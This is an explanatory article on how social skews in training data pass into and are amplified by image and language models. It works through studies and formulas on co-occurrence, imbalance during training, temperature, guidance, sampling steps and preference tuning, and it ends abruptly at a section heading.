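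For clear-cut traits, the average difference between real and generated pictures was only 0.71 percentage points for the portraits and 0.98 for the fashion photographs. For traits that come in degrees, it was 3.25 and 4.73 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the larger difference to the classifier. For example, if many faces fall close to its dividing line between young and old, a very slight increase in how old the generated faces look on average will move many of them across the line and noticeably raise the number classified as old.

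So a diffusion model on its own can follow its data quite closely. But the averages don't show whether the models made common traits more or less common. The experiment also leaves out text prompts and guidance, which every public image generator has. Guidance is a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more strongly but reduces their variety.

### Counting words that appear together

With text, researchers count words instead of faces. Raw counts mislead, because a common word such as "he" turns up near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

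PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Suppose "nurse" appears in 1% of passages and "she" in 20%. If the words were unrelated, 1% × 20% = 0.2% of passages would contain both. If 0.6% do, the pair is three times as common as chance predicts, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Suppose "he" appears in 30% of passages. Chance predicts that 0.3% will contain both "he" and "nurse", and if only 0.15% do, the PMI is log₂ 0.5 = −1. A PMI of zero means no association, and each extra point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

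In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PMI to test whether language models pick up stereotypes from words that appear together. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one that calls Italy full of lazy people and one that calls it full of diligent people. In the training text, they counted how often "Italy" occurs within 40 words of "lazy" and of "diligent", calculated a PMI for each, and subtracted one from the other. They then checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, adjusted for length. In a model without a preference, the stereotype would get the higher probability in 50% of the pairs.

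The study covers more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training, and the researchers ran the PMI comparison on 155 of them. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. In another run from the same starting point, the model chose the stereotype in 46% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs, one of the two tests, before training and in 58% after 20,000 steps. The overall level then changed little, even in post-training.

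At the start of training, the model's preferences were unrelated to the PMI figures. From step 2,000 onward, the two correlated significantly on both tests. The same happened in Pythia, which was trained on different text. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for sentence length and word frequency. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns the rest of language, by learning which words go together.

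The PMI result is good evidence for this because it links specific sentences to specific patterns in the text. The researchers also point out that bias rose with the model's ability to predict the last word of a story, with a correlation of 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs over pretraining. That is weaker support, since any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and both tests measure which of two ready-made sentences a model prefers, not what it writes in open-ended generation.

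### Same data, different bias

Models trained on the same text can end up with different biases, so co-occurrence alone doesn't determine them. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, which governs chance elements of training such as the model's initial state. The copies' overall CrowS-Pairs scores were similar, spanning 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44 points.

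CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so 19.44 points corresponds to 14 pairs. A developer who compares two models on such a small category could easily mistake a chance difference for a real improvement.

Changing the training data had inconsistent effects on bias. The researchers compared 25 models trained on different text. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one dataset and lowered it by 1.85 for another. In a series of models trained on blends of Dolma and a filtered web collection called DCLM-Baseline, the share of stereotyped choices on StereoSet didn't change steadily as the blend shifted from one source to the other.

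| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the blend | Stereotyped choices |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Some of this zigzag may be chance. The comparison of blends used only one seed for each blend, and on the same test, the ten Pythia copies had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. The models differ in size and design, so the Pythia figure is only a rough guide, but most of the steps in the table are not much bigger than what a new seed might produce. The peak at 75% is harder to attribute to chance.

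### From Dolma to what OLMo writes

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had a model write freely. For each of 220 occupations, they also sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 85%. Women were also rarer in the text than in the US workforce, so part of the skew comes from who gets written about, before any model is involved.

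They then had the pretrained version of OLMo 7B continue sentence openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". Together with two later, tuned versions, it produced over 3 million texts. The average distance from equal shares was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the pretrained model's output, so a typical split of 75 to 25 in the data became roughly 85 to 15 in the output.

The change varied by field. In installation and repair, the distance rose from 0.27 to 0.40. In personal care, one of the few fields where Dolma has many women, it fell from 0.08 to 0.02. Both changes fit a general shift toward men, which exaggerates the skew in male fields and shrinks it in female ones. Changing the sampling settings or the type of prompt had almost no effect, but the tuned versions shifted toward women.

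Thaler and colleagues describe the increase as amplification, but it may be smaller than it looks. In Dolma, they counted every gendered word in a sentence, including words about other people, as when a male plumber talks to a woman about her sink. In the output, they discarded any text that mentioned both genders. Removing mixed cases only from the output can make it look more skewed. Nobody has yet corrected the text figures in the way that Seshadri and colleagues corrected those for images. There is good evidence that the output follows the data, since the two correlated strongly across all the prompts and settings, but it is still unclear how much skew the model adds.

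### Does more data help?

Developers have improved models mostly by enlarging them and their datasets. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on a larger sample of the web also makes models fairer. It compared versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M with versions trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. Each model chose the best of eight labels for each of 597 standardised portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. One label was "human being", and the others were insulting, including "criminal", "suspicious person" and the names of several apes.

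The table gives the share of men whom two of the models labelled "criminal".

| | Smaller model, 400M pictures | Smaller model, 2B pictures | Larger model, 400M pictures | Larger model, 2B pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

With more data, the larger model applied the label far more often and the smaller one less often. Birhane and colleagues stress the increase in the larger model, where the rate for Black men rose by 65 points. But in the smaller model, the rate fell much further for White men than for Black men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46.

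The researchers warn that a different choice of labels or wording could reverse these results. A model that must pick from eight labels, seven of them insults, will produce extreme figures. LAION's curators also accepted looser matches between picture and caption for the larger dataset, so the two datasets differ in more than size. The audit shows that bias can be worse with more data, but it doesn't establish that size was the cause.

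Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pairs of pictures and text and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion, so the datasets differed only in size. All the models got the same amount of training, with pictures in the smaller datasets repeated more often. Like CLIP, these models match pictures with text and don't generate anything.

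Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made little difference on standard tests, which lean toward Western content, but it helped with things that are rare on the web. Accuracy at identifying where in the world a photograph of a household object was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Results also improved for languages such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web. Error rates became more equal between regions and income groups, but the extra data had no effect on how strongly the models associated occupations with men or women.

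Both can be true because the smaller dataset is a random sample of the larger one. A random tenth of a dataset contains about a tenth as many pictures of Telugu signs, perhaps too few to learn from, and enlarging the dataset fixes that. But the proportion of women among the nurses is about the same in the sample as in the whole, so adding more pictures of nurses only gives the model a more exact estimate of the same skewed share.

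Small datasets can contain a higher share of toxic text than larger ones. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares a small collection of text meant to resemble what children encounter with the text used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. The small collection mentions most social groups in similar proportions, but a larger share of its sentences is toxic or hateful.

Changing the mix of training data did change the results in the Google DeepMind experiment. When Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the data, performance improved in those languages and on the tests of cultural diversity, with little loss of performance in the common languages. A popular quality filter, which uses CLIP to keep the pictures that best match their captions, removed a disproportionate amount of material from outside the West. The loss of diversity remained even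 when the researchers started from 100 billion pairs.

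## Why does a model sometimes exaggerate the skew in its data?

Training by itself gives a model no reason to exaggerate. Suppose 70% of the sentences with a certain opening continue with "he" and 30% with "she". A language model's loss, the penalty that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "he" a probability of p, its average loss over these sentences is

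−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that exaggerated the split to 90/10 would have a loss of 0.76, so further training would push it back toward 70/30.

Stable Diffusion still exaggerated the skew in its data by a few percentage points after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for the mismatch between captions and prompts. One possible cause of exaggeration is that training ends before a model has learned a rare group well. There is stronger evidence that the software used to turn a trained model's estimates into words or pictures can also favour the majority.

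### Majority groups come first in training

The loss is an average over all examples, so a large group outweighs a small one. If a dataset has 97 men and 3 women, a change that lowers the loss by 0.1 for each man and raises it by 1 for each woman still lowers the average by 0.067. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average fastest, so it can easily make such a change.

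*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) treats the training loss as the sum of a part from the majority's examples and a part from the minority's. It proves that when the minority's part is small enough, almost any step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's part. The exceptions lie close to models that fit the majority and ignore the minority, which the paper calls stereotypical predictors. Each of these is close to another model that takes both groups into account. Training can approach the stereotypical predictor first and then take a long time to reach the other model, because the adjustments there are tiny. In one experiment with a minority of about 3%, the two models' parameters differed by only 0.6%, but moving from one to the other took 469 epochs (passes through the training data).

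They also measured the delay on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of 5,000 each. They removed most of the pictures from one class and trained networks to classify the pictures. The table shows how much longer the networks took to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall, so 100% means twice as long.

| Pictures kept in the rare class | Share of the whole dataset | MobileNetV2 (0.5 million parameters) | ResNet18 (11 million) | ResNet101 (42 million) |
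|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (50 pictures) | 0.1% | 450% | 292% | 145% |
| 10% (500 pictures) | 1.1% | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 30% (1,500 pictures) | 3.2% | 166% | 113% | 64% |

If ResNet18 needed 20 epochs to reach 90% accuracy overall, it would need about 78 to reach it on the rarest class. The delay vanished when 80% of the class's pictures were kept. The delay also depends on the accuracy threshold. At 99%, the ResNet18 figures are 61%, 49% and 31%. In census data where high-income women made up 3% of the examples, another network took 416% longer to reach 90% accuracy on them than overall.

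These networks classify examples and don't generate anything. They also caught up on the minority eventually, so the result predicts exaggeration mainly in models that are small or whose training stops early. A developer who watches only the average loss could easily stop too early, because a small minority hardly affects that average.

### Rare groups take shape later in a picture

An image generator settles some features of a picture before others. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, paused 320 half-finished pictures at twelve noise levels and restarted each one twelve times from every pause, with fresh noise each time. If eleven of the twelve restarts produced a horse, the picture was practically certain to become a horse. The generator, which was trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, settled on "animal" or "vehicle" before it settled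 on which animal, at about twice the noise level.

Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, calculated when a class first becomes distinguishable from the noise. They used a simplified model and artificial data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. At time t, the original picture has shrunk to a fraction e^(−t) of its strength and noise makes up the rest. Generation runs backward, from large t to zero. Leaving out constants, a class with a share b of the data becomes distinguishable when

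N × b × e^(−2t) ≈ 1

where N is the number of values that make up a picture. With N = 10,000, a class with 70% of the data emerges when the picture is at about 1.2% of its full strength, and a class with 30% at about 1.8%. Nicoletti and colleagues treat these as simultaneous, because for large pictures the gap is negligible compared with the length of the whole process. A class with 1% of the data emerges only at 10%.

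If an occupation is 70% male in the data, women should emerge without much delay, but a group with 1% of the pictures may emerge after the coarse features are settled. Emerging late does not by itself make the group too rare in the output, because a perfectly trained network would still draw it 1% of the time. Bias arises only if the network's errors favour the majority.

According to Nicoletti and colleagues, when a model learns a class depends more on how much the class's pictures vary than on its share of the data. The model learns classes with highly varied pictures first, though a strong imbalance in numbers can reverse the order. When a class has few pictures, the model takes longer to learn to draw new examples of it but starts copying its training pictures sooner. A developer who stops training for all classes at once may therefore stop too early for one class and too late for another.

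They tested part of this on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained each generator on 8,000 pictures of sneakers and one other item, with sneakers making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the total. The more varied the other item's pictures were, the earlier the model tended to copy them relative to the sneakers. When sneakers were scarcer, the model generally began copying them sooner relative to the other item. These results support the prediction about copying, but the experiment did not test whether the model draws rare classes less often than they appear in the data.

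### How temperature changes the odds

Once a language model has computed its probabilities, the software still has to pick a word. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the pick:

new probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the 70/30 split, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the probability of "he" rises from 70% to 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%.

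| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Every row uses the same model, which has learned the split in its data exactly. People choose low temperatures because they make the text more predictable and keep out unlikely words, many of which would be mistakes. But low temperatures also suppress "she" when it is less common but still correct.

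An audit that always takes the model's most likely word therefore can't measure how large a skew the model has learned. It would find "he" 100% of the time whether the model had learned a 51/49 or a 99/1 split in its favor.

Temperature applies to individual words, so lowering it can reverse the balance between groups. Suppose a model has to name a character. It gives "James" a probability of 40% and six women's names 10% each, so 60% of the characters should be women. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives James a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the six women's names a combined weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. James is now picked 73% of the time, although the model's original probabilities favoured women.

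These calculations cover one choice, but a text contains many, and a name early in a story can determine every later pronoun. If half of a model's prompts name occupations that lean 70/30 toward men and half name occupations that lean 70/30 toward women, a lower temperature makes each occupation more lopsided but leaves the overall total at 50/50. When Thaler and colleagues varied the sampling settings for OLMo 7B, the gender skew hardly changed. The arithmetic shows how low temperature can exaggerate a skew, but it doesn't predict how much a particular model's texts will change.

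### Guidance and the share of women without a prompt

Image generators have a setting with a similar effect. At each denoising step, the network makes two estimates of how to change the noisy picture, one using the prompt and one ignoring it. Guidance then adds w times the difference between them:

guided estimate = E(prompt) + w × [E(prompt) − E(no prompt)]

For "a photo of a lawyer", the difference contains whatever distinguishes pictures of lawyers from pictures in general. That includes suits and bookshelves, and it also includes being male if men are more common among the lawyers than among people in general.

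Many papers state this setting as a guidance scale equal to 1 + w, so w = 2 is a scale of 3 and a scale of 1 means no extra guidance. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give an idealised formula for the effect on the probability of each picture. If one treats all pictures of men as alike, and all pictures of women, it becomes

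new share of a group ∝ (its share given the prompt)^(1+w) / (its share without a prompt)^w

Suppose the model draws 70% of lawyers as men without extra guidance, and 50% of people as men when there is no prompt. With w = 2, men get 0.7³ / 0.5² = 1.372 and women get 0.3³ / 0.5² = 0.108. Men's share is then 1.372 / 1.480, or about 93%.

Real samplers (the programs that carry out the denoising steps) only approximate this idealised distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither of two widely used samplers produces it exactly. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, also proved this and found that stronger guidance pushes the output toward the edge of what fits the prompt. Past a certain strength, an imperfect network produces pictures unlike any real example. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do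 in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the output of a related type of generator departs from the idealised distribution at every positive level of guidance.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) exactly solved a simplified case. In that case, the pictures that fit the prompt form several clusters, and those drawn without a prompt form one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates what is distinctive about each cluster and concentrates the output around the one picture that results when every value in the starting noise is zero.

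Their solution gives a smaller shift for the lawyers if men and women form two well-separated clusters on a line, with the cloud centred between them. Without extra guidance, every starting value above −0.52 standard deviations leads to a man, and 70% of starting values are above that. With w = 2, the boundary moves to −0.52 × √3 ≈ −0.91, and 82% are above it. Guidance still exaggerates the skew in this example, but the split is about 82/18 rather than the 93/7 given by the idealised formula.

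Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, using data with a known skew. They trained a generator on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with digits standing in for occupations and colours for gender. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance scale of 1, the shares in the output differed from those in the data by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as the scale rose, with about two thirds of the change coming between the two lowest scales. So in this experiment, the network had learned the skew almost exactly, and guidance caused most of the exaggeration.

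They then asked public image models for faces in 33 occupations at five guidance scales. For FLUX.2, the scales ran from 1 to 5, and the default is 4. The share of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scale that produced the most women and the one that produced the fewest. A figure for FLUX.2's gender bias therefore means little unless the guidance scale is given too.

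A higher guidance scale didn't always increase the share of whichever gender is the majority in an occupation's real workforce. Kim and colleagues tested this on 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, using four wordings for each.

| Model | Majority gained, male-majority jobs | Majority gained, female-majority jobs | Average gain in those cases (male / female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% | 70.8% | 8.4 / 5.2 points |
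| FLUX.2 | 96.2% | 39.6% | 18.2 / 13.1 points |

Under the formula, guidance may exaggerate skew because it pushes a group's share further from what it would be without a prompt. Suppose 62% of the people a model draws without a prompt are women. For an occupation split evenly between men and women at a scale of 1, setting w = 2 raises the men's share to about 73%. Even when women make up 60% of an occupation at a scale of 1, their share would drop to about 56%.

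The two models behaved much like this. The share of women in images of an occupation tended to fall at higher guidance scales if it was below about 61% at the lowest scale in Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% in FLUX.2. As a test, Kim and colleagues shifted the estimate made without a prompt toward men. The thresholds fell to 52% and 50%, and the difference in how strongly guidance amplified male and female majorities shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points in one model and from 8.2 to 4.7 in the other. This is good evidence that the lean toward women in the estimate without a prompt causes much of the extra amplification toward men.

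The source of that lean is unknown, since the developers haven't published the training data. Kim and colleagues suggest that someone may have rebalanced the data or the training in favour of women. If so, the correction backfired at the guidance scales people normally use, because it made guidance push harder toward men.

The pattern is less regular with more than two groups. In Stable Diffusion 3, higher guidance increased the largest racial group's share among authors but reduced it among singers and scientists.

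### Do more steps make the skew worse?

The number of denoising steps also affects who appears in the pictures. For *How I Met Your Bias*, researchers changed only the settings of trained models and counted how many pictures matched the dominant pattern in the data. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", with 6 to 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Each figure is based on at least 673 pictures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A score for picture quality levelled off early, while the skew kept rising.

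The researchers didn't estimate the share of men among comparable lawyers in the training data, so the lawyer result shows that settings change the skew, but not whether any of them amplify it.

That comparison used coloured digits, for which the data's skew was known exactly. In one dataset, 90% of the digits appeared on their assigned background colour. With few steps, the generator paired digits with their assigned colours less often than the data did, and with many steps it did so more often. Stronger guidance also increased the match in a version with two digits. The same trained network could therefore reduce or amplify bias, depending on the number of steps.

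Their experiment with faces is harder to interpret because the skew in the training data is unclear. It used BFFHQ, a dataset in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The main description gives the share that fits this pattern as 95%, but some of the graphs give 99.5%. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), which uses the same dataset, states that 0.5% of the pictures go against the pattern, so 99.5% is probably correct. If 97% of the generated faces fit the pattern, that would be amplification against a baseline of 95% but a reduction against 99.5%. The higher baseline leaves only half a percentage point for amplification. The skew rises with the number of steps whichever baseline is correct, but the claim that the face generator went from reducing the skew to amplifying it depends on the baseline.

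The researchers offer two explanations for the effect of steps. The first is that when there are few steps, each one is large and imprecise, and the errors may carry some pictures toward rarer results. The second is that some samplers add fresh noise along the way, and each addition may shift a picture from a path toward a rare result to a path toward a common one, so more steps would give more chances for this to happen. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise, which fits the second explanation. In Stable Diffusion, however, the share of male lawyers rose with the number of steps whether or not the sampler added noise. The second explanation also works only if more pictures shift from rare to common than the other way. That would require some error in the network or the sampler, because with a perfect network and very small steps, added noise would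 leave the shares unchanged.

Khilar found that more steps can reduce imbalance. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each of its ten classes, but a generator that NVIDIA trained on it produced too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. Khilar measured the imbalance as the average size of ln(actual frequency / expected frequency). A value of 0.17 means a class is typically about 19% too common or 16% too rare.

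| Sampler | Steps | Pictures | Imbalance | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injects fresh noise | 256 | 2,000 | 0.171 | 0.054 |
| Injects fresh noise | 512 | 1,500 | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Injects fresh noise | 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.076 |
| No fresh noise | 18 | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.024 |

Doubling the steps from 256 to 512 reduced the imbalance, but doubling them again made no difference. The same classes remained too common or too rare, so part of the imbalance comes from the network. The imbalance was worse in an older generator, where frogs made up 19% of the pictures and dogs and ships about 6% each, though each should have made up 10%. The classes that NVIDIA's model produced too often tended to have more varied pictures. That fits the theory of Nicoletti and colleagues, although a correlation of 0.5 across ten classes is weak evidence.

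The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If extra steps bring the output closer to what the network learned, they will increase the skew in a network trained on lopsided data and reduce accidental imbalance in one trained on balanced data. This would explain why the share of male lawyers rose while the errors in the CIFAR-10 classes fell. It wouldn't explain why the digit generator exaggerated the skew in its data. That still requires an error in the network or the sampler.

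The experiments also differ in step count, prompting and guidance. The lawyer pictures were generated in at most 250 steps, which is about where Khilar's comparison of noise-injecting samplers begins. Khilar's generator used no prompt or guidance, whereas Stable Diffusion normally runs with strong guidance. Separating these explanations would require training one generator on data with a known skew, then varying the number of steps, the fresh noise and the guidance independently.

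Auditors need many pictures to measure a model's bias because the result depends on the model's settings. Rahman and colleagues propose judging a model by its worst gap across several guidance scales, and give a cautious formula for the margin of error. With five scales and 100 pictures at each, the margin is about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,000 pictures per scale, or 5,000 for a single prompt.

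## What happens to the skew when models are tuned on human preferences or trained on generated content?

Post-training can strengthen or reverse a skew that a model learned in pretraining. Preference tuning favours what most judges prefer, and with the usual settings it can favour it far more strongly than the judges do. Generated text can also end up in the training data of later models, which then learn whatever skew it contains.

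### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Preference tuning usually has three steps. Judges choose the answer they prefer from each pair. A reward model then learns to give answers scores that predict those choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this does when judges disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of the judges prefers A. The standard reward model learns scores r(A) and r(B) that satisfy

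p / (1 − p) = e^(r(A) − r(B))

The language model that best balances score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(its score / β)

where β is the strength of the pull toward the starting model. Dividing this expression for A by the one for B, and substituting the first equation, gives

odds of A after tuning = (odds of A before) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

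Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 60% of judges prefer A, the odds in favor of A are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the tuned odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A about 98% of the time. The table shows other cases with even starting odds.

| Judges who prefer A | A after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
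|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

This is mathematically the same as sampling from the judges' split at a temperature of β. But a user can raise the temperature setting again, whereas tuning changes the model itself. When Slocum and colleagues raised a tuned model's temperature to 1.4, its stories became more varied but also contained many non-words.

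The result also depends on the starting odds. Suppose a model writes about a man in 90% of its stories, and 60% of judges prefer the versions about a woman. Tuning raises the odds that a story is about a woman from 1/9 to about 6.4, so women appear in 87% of the stories. A mild preference among judges can therefore reverse a strong skew from pretraining. If the judges are evenly split, the skew doesn't change.

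The formula describes the best possible solution to the training problem, but real training may stop well short of it. Judges also rarely compare two stories that differ only in the character's gender. They may choose the better-written one, and if the better-written stories are more often about women, the reward model may learn to score stories about women higher.

Slocum and colleagues tuned a model from the company Mistral with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that has the same best solution as reinforcement learning from human feedback but needs no separate reward model. They asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The tuned model often repeated the same name for the doctor, gender and family relationship.

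Whether this exaggeration does harm depends on why judges disagree. In HH-RLHF, the public dataset used for that experiment, judges disagree 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. If it is, the majority is probably right, and exaggerating its view removes mistakes, as a vote would. If the judges disagree because they have different tastes or values, the same procedure nearly eliminates the minority's preferred answer. The formula contains only p, so it gives the same result in both cases.

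Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety (with strength α) and one that keeps the model close to its starting point (with strength β). The exponent on the judges' odds then becomes 1/α. With α = 1 and even starting odds, a 60% majority stays at 60%. In their experiments, intermediate values of α worked best because answer quality fell when α was high.

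### Who the judges are

Because tuning can turn a small majority into near-unanimity, the choice of raters matters a great deal. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) says that current preference datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people. Even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, for models that may serve billions of users. Gârbacea also cites evidence that models predict the preferences of minority raters badly even when they predict those of the majority well.

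*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research by Sap and colleagues showing that raters' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. For example, a rater who reads a dialect as hostile may mark down answers written in it, and a model tuned on those ratings will learn to avoid the dialect.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' content moderation judgements with those of human raters. When the models were profiled on three datasets other than the raters', they matched women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most closely and men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa least closely. When the models were profiled on the same dataset as the raters, the best-matching groups varied from model to model. The comparison doesn't establish that preference tuning caused these resemblances, since the pretraining data could also have caused them.

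Some ratings may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. If the errors had been purely random, removing these raters should have made little difference to the averages.

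Under the formula, such changes matter most when raters are almost evenly split. Suppose removing some raters moves support for answer A from 52% to 48%. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the tuned model goes from giving A 69% of the time to 31%. With β = 0.01, it goes from almost always giving A to almost never.

Raters may also reinforce the skew from pretraining. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), as summarised in Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), reports that raters tend to prefer answers that the pretrained model was already likely to give, even when choosing between equally correct ones. If a male engineer is the more typical character, a slight preference for typical text would favour him, and tuning would amplify that advantage.

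### More women in OLMo 3's stories

In practice, post-training has moved at least one well-documented model in the other direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of it after each stage of post-training. The stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning with DPO, and training on tasks that a computer can check.

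The pretrained model and the three later versions wrote 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, at four temperatures. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the narratives. For the other 9,600, a second model labelled the gender from names, titles and pronouns. The second model's labels were correct for 90.5% of the narratives with a stated gender.

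The odds of a female character rose at each stage. The last two columns of the table convert the odds into percentages for two hypothetical occupations.

| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to the pretrained model | 95% interval | Women, if 10% at first | Women, if 50% at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| After preference tuning | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 24% | 73% |
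| After training on checkable tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 26% | 76% |

Most of the rise came before preference tuning, so the judges' preferences can't explain it. Preference tuning multiplied the odds by only another 1.2, and it may have had no effect, since the intervals overlap.

The largest jump also coincides with a change of prompt. A pretrained model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a first-person self-description and the opening of a narrative to continue. They asked the later versions to write a narrative. Some of the factor of 2.31 may come from the prompt rather than the training.

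Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Female words such as "she" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Neither figure explains why the odds of a woman appearing more than doubled. But these counts cover the whole corpus. If the examples that ask for a story have mostly female characters, the model could have learned the skew from those, just as image models learn what to draw for "mechanic" mainly from captions that don't mention gender.

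Whether the shift counts as an improvement depends on the baseline and on where the model started. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, the pretrained OLMo 3 already wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest, so the shift moved it further from that share. Thaler and colleagues also found a shift toward women in the tuned versions of the older OLMo 7B, but that model wrote about too few women before tuning.

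Stereotypes about particular jobs persisted. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. These differences are far larger than the effect of any training stage. Stating that the worker had a degree doubled the odds that the character was female. Higher sampling temperatures lowered those odds, as expected if women were the majority for most of the occupations.

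When the prompt stated the gender, post-training affected narratives about men and women differently, which counting female characters would not show. Narratives about men were more varied in content than the pretrained model's after every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For narratives about women, the increase was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and not significant after the later stages.

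### Why other tests show little change

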